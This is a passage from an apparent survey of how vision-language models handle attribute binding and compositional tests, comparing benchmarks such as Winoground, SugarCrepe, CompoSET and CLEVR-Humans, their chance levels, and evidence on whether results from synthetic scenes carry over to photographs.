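| random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| UNITER (best text score) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| FLAVA (best image score) | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| VinVL (best group score) | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

No model reached the chance level for the image or group score. Models did worst when both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and a similar background. Most had a group score of zero on these puzzles. Thrush and colleagues take this as a sign that the models always gave one photograph the higher score whatever the caption, or one caption the higher score whatever the photograph.

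### Why the chance level is one in six

The text score depends on two comparisons. If the numbers being compared are random, each comparison comes out right half the time, so the chance of passing both is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same is true of the image score. The group score requires passing both tests, but they use the same four numbers and so are not independent, which means the chance of passing both is not simply 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

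To pass the group test, both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. Four random scores can fall in 4! = 24 orders. The correct pairings take the top two places in 2! × 2! = 4 of these orders, because the two correct pairings can come in either order, and so can the two wrong ones:

P(group) = 4/24 = 1/6 ≈ 16.7%

This is the chance level for a model whose four scores are independent random numbers. A real model that doesn't understand the captions may behave quite differently.

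### Other reasons Winoground is hard

Some of the puzzles require much more than binding. In *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), Diwan, Berry and colleagues reviewed all 400 and tagged those with other difficulties. One puzzle requires the knowledge that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear is not, and another requires reading the French words for hot and cold. In 38 puzzles, the detail that matters is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the puzzles were tagged as needing complex reasoning and 12.5% as having unusual wording.

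Some captions fit both photographs, or don't quite fit either, so the answer is clear only when both captions and both photographs are seen together. Neither the models nor the crowd workers saw them that way. Other puzzles are arguably too easy as tests of binding because the words change their meaning as well as their order, as in one that uses the idiom "fishing for compliments".

This left 171 puzzles without any of the tags. These were still hard for CLIP, which beat chance on all three measures only on the puzzles where words change their meaning. The extra difficulties therefore explain only part of the low scores.

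Diwan and colleagues also had models search for the right caption among all 800. CLIP ranked it in the top ten for 78.4% of the photographs, UNITER for 55.4% and LXMERT for 15.6%. LXMERT often failed to find captions on the right subject, whereas CLIP usually found the subject but couldn't choose between the two similar captions. The models' group scores on Winoground were all low and hardly show this difference.

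In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues automatically reworded the captions so that the two in each puzzle no longer shared all their words. The models' text vectors distinguished the rewordings of one caption from those of the other, but the models were no better at matching them to the photographs. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main problem may be connecting text with images rather than understanding the text. This agrees with a later finding by Koishigarina and colleagues that CLIP's separate image and text vectors contain information about binding that isn't reflected in their similarity score.

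### ARO, NegCLIP and SugarCrepe

Writing puzzles by hand is slow, so later tests generated foils automatically. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced one such test, ARO (attribution, relation and order), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (2023). Each question has one image, its correct caption and foils that swap attributes, reverse a relation or rearrange the words. The researchers found that models often treat a caption as little more than a list of words.

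They also proposed a remedy, NegCLIP, which is CLIP fine-tuned on captions together with foils in which parts of the caption have changed places.

But a model can sometimes reject an automatic foil without looking at the picture. Swapping the nouns in "a man riding a horse", for example, gives the implausible "a horse riding a man". Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that models could spot many foils in the existing tests from the text alone. For their own test, they had a language model write more natural foils, had people check them, and balanced the questions so that plausibility and grammar no longer revealed the correct caption.

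Training on foils improves scores on SugarCrepe much more than on Winoground. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) compared 22 dual encoders on both benchmarks. NegCLIP, which was trained on foils, scored 83.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 78.6% for the version of CLIP it started from (guessing gives 50%). On Winoground, NegCLIP's group score was 8.0%, compared with 7.5% for the same CLIP model. CLoVe, also trained on foils, had the highest SugarCrepe score of the 22, at 84.9%, but scored only 4.8% on Winoground.

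One possible reason is that ARO and SugarCrepe change only the caption. A model can improve on them by becoming more sensitive to details in text, even if its image vectors barely reflect those details. It may also learn that altered captions are usually wrong, and these tests don't include altered captions that are still correct.

### CompoSET: one change to a crowded scene

Winoground has two photographs per puzzle, but they usually come from different places and show different things. On average, about 97% of the pixels differ. A model may therefore prefer one photograph for reasons that have nothing to do with the caption. Delisle and Perona wanted pairs of pictures that differ in a single respect, so they made them like this:

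1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generative vision-language model, describes a scene with many objects, and an image generator draws it.
2. Claude proposes changes to single details, such as making a red metal tin blue.
3. The image generator redraws the scene with the change and is told to keep everything else the same.
4. Claude writes short, medium and long captions for both versions. The short ones might be "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin".
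5. One of the researchers checks the result and discards it if anything else has changed or the caption is ambiguous.

After 22.4% of the attempted edits were discarded, 1,776 remained across 80 scenes, about 22 per scene. On average, an edit changes 8% of the pixels. In a further check of 300 pairs, only two had unintended changes. The scenes are crowded, averaging about 21 detected objects, compared with five in Winoground.

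All 22 dual encoders had group scores below 16.7%. The highest was 13.9%, from a large version of SigLIP 2. These are the results for four of the models on some of the 16 types of edit:

| Edit | CLIP | NegCLIP | SigLIP 2 | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change the colour of one object | 20.4% | 30.6% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| swap the colours of two objects | 2.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| change the material of one object | 1.7% | 4.3% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
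| swap the materials of two objects | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| change what someone is doing | 7.9% | 13.2% | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| change the number of objects | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| move one object | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| all edits | 4.4% | 7.0% | 13.9% | 13.7% |

Comparing colour changes with colour swaps gives the clearest evidence about binding. If a red tin turns blue, a model can succeed by detecting that the picture contains less red and more blue. If a red tin and a blue bottle swap colours, that cue no longer helps, and the model has to bind each colour to its object. The models did far better on colour changes than on swaps, just as CLIP did far better with one rendered block than with two.

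DreamLIP was the only model to score above 6% on colour swaps. It was trained on detailed captions written by a generative model, and each image came with several shorter captions describing parts of it. This may have helped it learn more about which object has which property. Its overall score stayed about the same for short and long captions, while most of the other models lost two or three points as the captions grew longer.

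Training on text foils helped slightly with Delisle and Perona's pictures, since NegCLIP scored higher than the original CLIP (4.4%), from which it was fine-tuned. Delisle and Perona conclude that the training doesn't carry over to their pictures, because NegCLIP scored lower than a version of CLIP trained on a public web dataset (7.8%). That comparison is a little unfair because NegCLIP wasn't fine-tuned from that version.

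Almost 95% of the variation in how often models solved an item was between edits of the same scene, and about 5% was between scenes. A test with one edit per scene could therefore easily make a scene look hard or easy by chance.

### What a score below chance means

A group score well below chance doesn't show that a model prefers the wrong answer, although Delisle and Perona draw that conclusion from the colour swaps.

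Suppose a model ignores the relation between caption and image entirely. It has a general liking for some images, *g*, and for some captions, *h*, and it adds the two:

score(image, caption) = *g*(image) + *h*(caption)

For images 1 and 2 and their captions, the two correct pairings have a total score of

[*g*(1) + *h*(1)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(2)]

and the two wrong pairings have a total of

[*g*(1) + *h*(2)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(1)]

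These totals are always equal because they contain the same four terms. A model passes the group test only if each correct pairing scores higher than each wrong one, which requires the correct pairings to have the larger total. This model's group score is therefore 0%, not 16.7%, even though it does not score the wrong matching higher than the correct one.

The same idea applies to real models, whose scores depend partly on whether the caption fits. Any set of four scores has an average and three differences:

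- *m*, the matching signal, is (correct pairings − wrong pairings) / 4.
- *p*, the caption preference, is (scores of caption 1 − scores of caption 2) / 4.
- *q*, the image preference, is (scores of image 1 − scores of image 2) / 4.

The model passes the text test if *m* > |*p*|, the image test if *m* > |*q*|, and the group test only if *m* is larger than both. In the mug example, *m* is 0.0075, *p* is 0.0225 and *q* is 0.0025, so the model passes the image test but fails the text and group tests. Its scores favour the correct pairings to some extent, but its general preference for "a mug in some grass" is three times as strong.

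The chance level of 1/6 also follows from this. With random scores, each of the three differences has a one-in-three chance of being the largest in size, and *m* is positive half the time.

It may also explain why the two tests are hard in different ways. Winoground's photographs differ a lot while its captions contain the same words, so image preferences should matter more, and most models do have lower image scores than text scores. CompoSET's pictures are nearly identical, and all 22 dual encoders have higher image scores than text scores.

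Delisle and Perona report that on What's Up, a test of spatial relations between two objects, CLIP mostly preferred certain words whatever the picture showed. When the choice was between "on" and "under", CLIP chose correctly 92.2% of the time if the answer was "on" but only 22.3% if it was "under". Across all the relations, it picked the right caption 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, but its group score was only 1.2%.

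The near-zero scores on colour swaps could have the same cause. To find out whether a model prefers the wrong assignment, researchers would have to count how often *m* is negative. If the model is merely insensitive, *m* should be negative about half the time.

### Does the group score understate ability?

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes a matching score that counts a puzzle as solved if the two correct caption-image pairings score higher in total than the two wrong ones. There are only two ways to pair two captions with two images, so the chance of solving a puzzle by guessing rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

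The table compares the two scores on Winoground and on ColorSwap, a test in which the captions have the same words but the colours belong to different objects:

| Model | Winoground, group | Winoground, matching | ColorSwap, group | ColorSwap, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 7.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% | 77.7% |
| SigLIP | 10.3% | 67.0% | 30.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 97.4% |

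CLIP's matching score on ColorSwap is far above 50%, so it favoured the right assignment of colours much more often than the wrong one, even though its group score is below chance. The same may not be true of CompoSET, because ColorSwap's pictures also differ in other ways that might help a model.

Much of the increase comes from the higher chance level. SigLIP's 67% on Winoground is only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score, and CLIP's 60% is a fifth of the way. The matching score also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. Someone searching a photo library for "a mug in some grass" can't give the model that information. The matching score is better for finding out whether a model has any relevant information, while the group score comes closer to measuring whether that information is strong enough to use.

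Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 is the first model to beat people on Winoground, but they compare its matching score of 91.4% with people's group score of 85.5%. The matching score lets a model use the fact that each caption belongs to a different photograph. People couldn't use this fact because they judged one photograph and one caption at a time. GPT-4.1's group score was about 16 points below theirs.

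The researchers then used the matchings to train the model on the test itself, without giving it the right answers:

1. For each puzzle, the model chooses the matching with the higher total score.
2. The program keeps the matchings that win by a wide margin, usually 15–30% of them at first.
3. It fine-tunes the model on these matchings as if they were correct.
4. It lowers the required margin and repeats the process, up to ten times, until it includes nearly all the puzzles.

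This raised SigLIP's matching score on Winoground from 67.0% to 72.5%. On MMVP-VLM, a test with pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse, the score rose from 81.5% to 89.4%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 88.5%, although GPT-4.1 had no such training. The method also improved results on What's Up and SugarCrepe in their usual form, where the model has one image and several captions. The two scores are the same in that form, so a change of measure can't explain those improvements.

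Knowing which images and captions belong to the same group helped a great deal. With all of Winoground's images and captions in one pool, SigLIP matched only 44.4% correctly before the extra training. On ColorSwap, it still matched 88.0% correctly.

### Testing one detail at a time

A model may reject the right caption because it doesn't recognise a detail, or because it recognises the detail but loses track of it in a longer sentence. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, built a test called SCoDA to tell these failures apart. They used scene graphs from Visual Genome to write captions with up to 12 parts, each of which is an object, an attribute or a relation. For every part they also wrote a short caption, and they put the same mistake in both. Here is an example of the method:

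| | Right caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| short caption | There is a sofa in the image. | There is a chair in the image. |
| full caption | A dark brown sofa is in the living room. | A dark brown chair is in the living room. |

Recognition is the model's accuracy on the short captions, where guessing gives 50%. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy lost when the same detail is in a full caption:

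integration gap = 1 − (accuracy on full captions / recognition)

For CLIP, recognition was 69.5% and the gap was 2.3%, so its accuracy on full captions was about 68%. A negative gap means that the full caption helped. The researchers tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | SugarCrepe | Recognition | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0% | 69.5% | 2.3% |
| NegCLIP | 85.0% | 72.8% | 3.0% |
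| CE-CLIP, also trained on foils | 87.0% | 72.6% | 3.7% |
| MACCO, trained to fill in hidden concepts | 84.7% | 70.8% | 0.4% |
| CLIC, trained on combined images and captions | 84.0% | 70.8% | −0.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3% | 86.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7% | 89.8% | 0.2% |

(The SugarCrepe scores for CLIP and NegCLIP are slightly higher than those of Delisle and Perona.)

NegCLIP and MACCO improved by similar amounts on SugarCrepe, but for different reasons. NegCLIP became better at recognising details but slightly worse at keeping track of them in a full caption. MACCO's recognition improved less, but the gap between its recognition of details and its handling of them in full captions nearly disappeared. A higher SugarCrepe score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at combining parts.

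The models differ much more in recognition than in the gap. CLIP made most of its mistakes even when the caption was about a single detail, and the two generative models did better mainly because they recognised far more.

SCoDA hardly tests binding, so its results don't show that binding is a minor problem. Its foils replace a detail with one that isn't recorded in the scene, and never swap the properties of two objects. A model could reject "chair" because it detects no chair in the image. The test is therefore more like CompoSET's colour changes, on which dual encoders did fairly well, than its colour swaps.

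Gandhi and colleagues also studied what makes long captions hard, using questions with four foils each. Extra parts mostly caused errors about parts of the same type. For example, adding objects to a caption made a wrong object harder to spot, while adding attributes had much less effect. One cause may be that dual encoders' text vectors for the right caption and its foil became more similar as parts of the same type were added. In generative models, extra objects did less harm, but extra attributes still considerably lowered accuracy on attributes.

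### Generative models

Generative models do much better than dual encoders on most of these tests. On Winoground, the best model of 2022 had a group score of 14.5%, while GPT-4.1 scored 69.8%. The previous record was 58.8%, set by GPT-4V with specially designed prompts. On ColorSwap, GPT-4.1 scored 91.1% on the strict group measure, so it could usually tell which object had which colour.

CompoSET is harder. Delisle and Perona tested several generative models on 200 of its items:

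| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 36.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about three times as high as the best dual encoder. Because the test had only 200 items, the model's true score could be about seven points higher or lower. The model also wrote the dataset's captions, which might have given it a small advantage.

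The first three models in the table answered four separate questions, each a choice between two captions or two images, instead of giving each pairing a score. Someone guessing independently would get all four right one time in 16, or 6.3%, so the 16.7% line doesn't really apply to these models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are below that line, but their scores of 12–13% may be better than guessing.

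The models' low image scores probably come partly from a preference for one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second. The researchers asked every question in both orders, which makes the comparison fairer, but the preference can still hide how well a model can tell the images apart.

Qwen2-VL was scored by the probability it assigned to each caption given the image. This method works reasonably well for comparing two captions of the same picture but badly for comparing two pictures, because some images make almost any caption more probable. The score of 0.5% is therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen2-VL could detect the difference if asked directly.

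More capable models have come out since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do. Delisle and Perona also don't report the generative models' results for each type of edit, so it is unclear how many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors were failures of binding and how many were failures to notice a small change in a crowded picture.

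## From synthetic scenes to photographs and everyday language

Many of the experiments so far used blocks, letters or grid worlds, whereas people mostly use vision-language models with photographs and ordinary language. Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over how much we can learn from these simple worlds about realistic ones.

### The case for synthetic tests

Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) argued for synthetic tests and presented *ShapeWorld*, a program that draws coloured shapes and writes captions about them. A model has to decide whether a caption such as "There is a green square" is true of the picture. The program can determine the correct answer because it keeps a list of the shapes and turns each caption into a logical formula.

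One advantage of synthetic scenes is that researchers can control what training leaves out. ShapeWorld has eight shapes and seven colours, which make 56 shape-colour pairs. Kuhnle and Copestake used 50 for training, three for checking progress and three for testing (yellow rectangles, cyan ellipses and magenta crosses).

A synthetic world also has fewer accidental cues. In VQAv1, an early collection of questions about photographs, "yes" is the right answer to 71% of yes-or-no questions (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2019, *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models*). Networks that treat a question as an unordered set of words had done well on photographs, but in ShapeWorld one such network did no better than a network that couldn't see the picture.

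Finally, an experimenter can test one ability at a time. One network judged 78% of captions correctly when the picture showed a single shape in a held-out colour. It rejected 96% of captions with the wrong colour but only 58% of those with the wrong shape. An image network trained only to name colours and shapes was about 98% accurate, so the shapes were not hard to recognise. With two shapes and a spatial relation, no network scored much above 60%, and guessing would score 50%.

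Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, adds that researchers often confuse two purposes of testing. To predict how well a system will work in an application, they need data from that application. To find out whether it can count, they would do better to make pictures that vary the number of objects and the distractors than to collect photographs and pick out the questions that begin with "How many".

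### The case against

The same simplicity limits what we can conclude from a good score. ShapeWorld uses fewer than 100 nouns, adjectives and similar words, and CLEVR has three shapes. The survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) argues that computer-made scenes often lack the difficult lighting, variety of objects and ambiguity of photographs, and that CLEVR's questions don't reflect what users would want to ask.

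Researchers may also fit their methods to how the data is generated. NS-VQA, for example, learned from the programs behind CLEVR's questions, but ordinary questions about photographs don't come with programs. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that many leading designs exploit quirks of the datasets they were first tested on.

After several networks had quickly mastered CLEVR, *DDRprog* (2018) argued for harder synthetic tasks instead of a return to photographs, because testing new ideas on photographs is slow and expensive. Pearson and colleagues still defend simple pictures as a way to expose weaknesses that complex scenes might hide. Their argument is a good reason to take failures on simple pictures seriously, but a high score on them doesn't show that a model will succeed on photographs.

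Three kinds of evidence can help show whether results from synthetic tests carry over to realistic ones. Researchers can compare one model's scores on both tests, check whether both rank a group of models in the same order, or train a model on synthetic data and see whether it improves on real photographs. The answers can differ, since if every model loses 30 points on photographs, for example, the scores don't carry over but the ranking does.

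### People's questions about CLEVR scenes

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) introduced CLEVR-Humans, which keeps CLEVR's pictures and replaces the template questions with ones that people wrote. Crowd workers saw some CLEVR questions and then wrote new ones that they thought a smart robot would find hard, limited to questions whose answers occur in CLEVR. Three other workers answered each question, and the researchers removed any question that most of the three got wrong. About 32,000 questions remained, of which 17,817 are for training.

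*Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compiles results for later models. The first two rows below come from the 2017 paper.

| Model | Trained on CLEVR only | Also trained on CLEVR-Humans |
|---|---|---|
| text-only baseline | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| module network that predicts programs | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| FiLM | 56.6% | 75.9% |
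| MAC | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| MDETR | 59.9% | 81.7% |

FiLM, MAC and MDETR all score about 98% or more on CLEVR itself, so they lost around 40 points on the new questions, even though the type of picture was the same. Some of these questions reword familiar ones, while others use words such as "left" differently from CLEVR or require new skills. Hudson and Manning found that many of the errors MAC still made after extra training involved reflections, stability, relative distances or negation.

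Much of the difficulty lay in understanding the questions. When Perez and colleagues trained FiLM on CLEVR-Humans, they adjusted only the part that processes the question, and accuracy still rose by 19 points. The model could then answer questions about reflections and about which object blocks another, but it still did poorly on hypothetical questions.

Kim and colleagues found a way to use a template-trained model without further training. GPT-4 receives the human question but not the picture, and generates up to 20 simpler questions in CLEVR's format for MDETR to answer. For example, to determine whether two cyan balls are the same size, it can generate a question about whether there is a large cyan ball and then one about whether there is a small one. This raised accuracy from 59.5% to 74.3%. The vision version of GPT-4 scored 60.1%, but it is now several generations old.

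The method also helped with chest X-rays, which are real images. On questions with two or three possible answers, written by clinical trainees and physicians, it raised a template-trained model's accuracy from 59.5% to 67.5% in one collection and from 69.4% to 73.9% in another.

Template language thus makes a test easier for reasons that have little to do with vision. VisualBERT scored about ten points lower on COVR's photographs when the questions were reworded, and GLT, which did so well on CLOSURE, scored below MAC on CLEVR-Humans. Using a language model pretrained on ordinary text can help. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with such a model on only template commands in a simulated room, and it followed people's own instructions well above chance. Today's generative models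 are trained on ordinary language from the start, so unfamiliar wording should affect them less.

### The same objects in plain and realistic pictures

CLEVR-Humans changes the language but not the pictures. *Auto-Comp* (February 2026) varies both the setting of the picture and the style of its caption. Each item starts with two or three everyday objects and their colours or positions. The minimal version has a caption such as "a monitor to the left of a bicycle on a white background". For the realistic version, a language model writes a natural sentence about the same objects, perhaps placing them in a photography studio. An image generator then makes a picture from each caption.

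Other programs then check that the right objects are present and have the right colours or positions. Their results matched human judgements at least 94% of the time. The benchmark has about 175,000 pictures, including 39,234 pairs in which both versions passed.

The researchers use two kinds of wrong caption:

- In the **swap test**, objects exchange colours or places. With two objects, "a red cube and a blue sphere" becomes "a blue cube and a red sphere". With three, there are five wrong captions.
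- In the **confusion test**, objects and colours can also repeat, as in "a red cube and a red sphere". This gives 15 wrong captions for the colours of two objects and 728 for three.

By the researchers' formula, the 15 would include the correct caption with its two halves swapped, which is still true. People answered about 96% of the questions correctly, so the test probably excludes such captions or counts them as correct.

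Twenty dual encoders took the tests. With two objects on a white background, the CLIP models scored 55–71% on colour swaps and the SigLIP models 69–74%. With three objects, all 20 scored between 14% and 19%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. These are the results of two of the largest models on the matched pairs:

| Test | Chance | CLIP, minimal | CLIP, realistic | SigLIP 2, minimal | SigLIP 2, realistic |
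|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colours of two objects, swap | 50% | 68.2% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| colours of two objects, confusion | 6.3% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 52.3% | 41.8% |
| colours of three objects, swap | 16.7% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| colours of three objects, confusion | 0.1% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 16.8% | 9.7% |
| positions of two objects, swap | 50% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 61.4% | 75.2% |
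| positions of two objects, confusion | 25% | 60.7% | 67.6% | 61.2% | 72.4% |
| positions of three objects, swap | 16.7% | 25.0% | 35.9% | 24.6% | 42.0% |
| positions of three objects, confusion | 0.9% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 13.4% | 17.7% |

A realistic setting improved results on positions but worsened them on colours. The researchers think that a full scene gives useful cues about layout, while its many other colours distract the model. A white background can therefore make a task harder, and CLIP's trouble with left and right in rendered pictures may partly reflect how bare they are.

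The harm to colour binding is less certain. Scores fell by only one to three points on the swap test, which measures binding most directly. Models also recognised single objects less well in realistic scenes. The SigLIP 2 model's accuracy at choosing the colour of one object fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, so some of its errors with two objects may be failures of recognition. Because the picture and the wording change together, the comparison can't show which caused a difference.

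Generative models did much better on swaps. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters got 82–90% of the three-object colour swaps right. On the confusion test with three objects, they reached at most 40%, far above chance but far below human accuracy.

Both versions in *Auto-Comp* are computer-generated. *BYO-Eval* (2025) had models count one to eight chess pieces in computer-generated images and in matching photographs of real pieces. Most models gave similar answers to both. However, the scene was tidy, the objects were familiar, and counting them doesn't require binding.

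### Do synthetic and real tests rank models alike?

Shrestha and colleagues trained five existing networks and one of their own, RAMEN, on synthetic and real collections. They gave all the networks the same type of image features to make the comparison fair. Two of the tests, CoGenT's Condition B and the photograph-based CVQA, use combinations withheld from training. If CVQA's training questions mention green plates and red lights, its test might include a question about red plates.

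| Model | CLEVR | CoGenT, Condition B | VQAv2 (photographs) | CVQA (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.0% | 90.4% | 54.4% | 51.0% |
| RAMEN | 96.9% | 89.1% | 66.0% | 58.9% |
| Relation Network | 96.0% | 84.7% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| BAN | 90.8% | 79.5% | 67.4% | 57.4% |
| UpDn | 80.0% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 57.0% |
| QCG | 46.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.5% |

MAC was best on CLEVR and worst on VQAv2, where BAN was best. Across these six models, the rank correlation between CLEVR and VQAv2 scores is about −0.1, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). It is also about −0.1 between the two tests with withheld combinations. So in 2019, a better score on synthetic scenes was no reason to expect a better score on photographs. RAMEN did well on both, which shows that a single design can handle both kinds of test.

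The synthetic ranking may still be right despite the disagreement, since a network can gain points on photographs by learning which answers are common. The CoGenT scores also need some caution, because MAC's 90.4% is well above the 78.3% that Jaiswal and colleagues reported, perhaps because the object detector behind the image features had trained on CLEVR scenes that included the withheld combinations.

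Recent general-purpose models that do better on synthetic images and videos, however, also tend to do better on real ones. *RealityBench* (2026) tested 22 such models on synthetic and real pictures from practical work. The rank correlation between synthetic and real scores was 0.68 for reading a tape measure, 0.79 for saying which side of a car is visible and 0.63 for judging the severity of damage. Across 17 models, scores on the synthetic videos in *SYNCR* (2026) had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with scores on two real-video tasks, or 0.78 and 0.87 after allowing for model size.

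Shrestha and colleagues compared designs by training each network from scratch on every dataset, whereas the 2026 studies compared already trained models that differ widely in general ability. A stronger model tends to do better at everything, which would produce a high correlation even if the synthetic test measured no specific skill. *SYNCR* acknowledges this and doesn't treat its result as proof that both tests involve the same skill. Neither 2026 study withheld combinations from training, so neither shows whether synthetic tests correctly rank these models at compositional generalisation.

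### Training CLIP on synthetic scenes

*Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (2023) introduced SyViC, a collection of 767,738 computer-generated images with captions. A 3D simulator places up to eight objects and four animated people in a scene and renders it from several angles. A simple grammar turns the simulator's records into a caption describing the objects, their properties, their positions and what the people are doing. Many images show the same things in different arrangements, so a model can't match them to their captions by recognising objects alone.

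The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these pictures, changing its weights only slightly so that it would not forget what it had learned. They also adjusted the look of the pictures to resemble frames from real videos. These are the results on tests with real photographs:

| Test | CLIP | CLIP trained on SyViC |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, average | 57.2% | 67.1% |
| ARO, relations | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| ARO, attributes | 63.2% | 66.9% |
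| VL-Checklist, average | 65.5% | 69.9% |
| Winoground, group score | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| ordinary recognition, 21 tasks | 56.1% | 55.3% |

CLIP's score rose by 9.9 points on ARO and by 4.3 on VL-Checklist, in which one word of the caption is wrong. Its score on ordinary recognition fell by 0.8 points. CLIP clearly learned something from the synthetic scenes that helps with photographs, but there is only weak evidence that it learned binding.

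ARO tests binding most directly with its attribute questions, which swap the properties of two objects, and scores on these questions improved least. When the researchers trained CyCLIP, a variant of CLIP, its average ARO score rose by 16.6 points, but its attribute score fell by 1.8. Most of the gain came from questions with scrambled captions, which a model can often answer by picking the well-formed sentence. On Winoground, the 1.5-point gain amounts to six of the 400 puzzles, and the group score stayed below 16.7%.

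*SugarCrepe* (2023) found that NegCLIP, which was trained on captions with replaced words, scored 94% on similar foils from ARO and a related test, close to people's 95%, but improved much less on more natural foils. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that models trained on foils also do substantially worse on SugarCrepe++, where they must rank two differently worded correct captions above a wrong one. This criticism applies only partly to SyViC, whose captions are all true of their own pictures. SyViC's gains also depended on training the image encoder, so CLIP had not merely learned to judge sentences. When that encoder was frozen, its ARO score rose by only 3.1 points and its VL-Checklist score hardly rose at all.

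Randomly varying the objects' colours as well as their sizes and materials lowered the VL-Checklist average from 69.9% to 66.3%. The researchers suspect that the unnatural colours taught the model false associations about real objects. In CLEVR, the same kind of variation lets a model learn that colour and shape are independent. But VL-Checklist's photographs mostly show things in their usual colours, so a model that has learned to ignore what colour things usually are can score lower than one that uses this information.

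### Training generative models

Training on very simple pictures can make generative models better at locating objects in photographs. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) divided each picture into nine regions and asked models which one an object was in, such as the top left. Guessing would score 11%. They trained models on 1,296 pictures of a single shape on a black background, then tested them on COCO photographs. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same number of COCO photographs, chosen to balance the objects and positions.

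| Model | Before training | Trained on shapes | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30% | 43% | 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 45% | 65% | 64% |
| Molmo 7B | 37% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39% | 60% | 61% |
| CLIP | 22% | 22% | 36% |

Training on the shapes improved the four generative models' scores by 13 to 21 points, and 130 pictures were enough for most of the improvement. The models scored 96–100% on new combinations of colour and shape in the synthetic test, but 43–65% on photographs. This gap shows how much a synthetic score can overstate a model's ability, even when the training helps.

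On average, training on the shapes worked about as well as training on the balanced photographs. Rizzoli and colleagues stress that the shapes worked better than COCO's full training set of 161,000 questions, but that comparison is less fair because training on the full set damaged the models, and LLaVA-NeXT ended up giving empty answers.

CLIP learned the task perfectly on shapes but did not improve on photographs. SyViC's far more varied scenes did help CLIP with photographs, so this failure may be due more to the simplicity of the pictures or to the task than to a general limitation of dual encoders.

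Three studies found similar gains with more complex scenes. In *FlowBench* (2026), training on questions about simulated rooms raised generative models' scores on real recordings by 16.9 to 25.0 points, although the recordings mostly showed objects on a table. In *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), models trained only on synthetic scenes seen from several viewpoints scored 9.2 points higher on a real test than models trained on that test's own training set. In *SpaRRTa* (2026), small classifiers that predict spatial relations from image encoders' representations did better when trained on rendered scenes and then photographs than when trained on photographs alone.

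All of these tasks concern space or motion. None of the studies trained a model on some attribute-object pairs in synthetic scenes and tested it on different pairs in photographs, which would be the most direct test of whether compositional generalisation carries over.

### Pictures from image generators

The pictures in older synthetic tests were usually simple, and the experimenter knew exactly what was in them. An image generator can produce nearly photographic pictures, but it may not draw what the prompt describes. *Auto-Comp* started with 100,000 sets of three coloured objects, and only about 3% of the minimal pictures passed every check. The surviving pictures are those the generator could draw, so they may leave out the hardest combinations. The generator also drew "over" more reliably than "under" and had trouble with colours such as magenta and olive. Even among CompoSET's single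 edits, a person had to discard more than a fifth.

A test's results can also depend on which version of an image generator made its pictures. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 78% on 100 questions about different cultures with real photographs chosen by people, 76% with pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and 55% with pictures from that generator's previous version. An experimenter who used only the older version might have blamed the model for the generator's mistakes.

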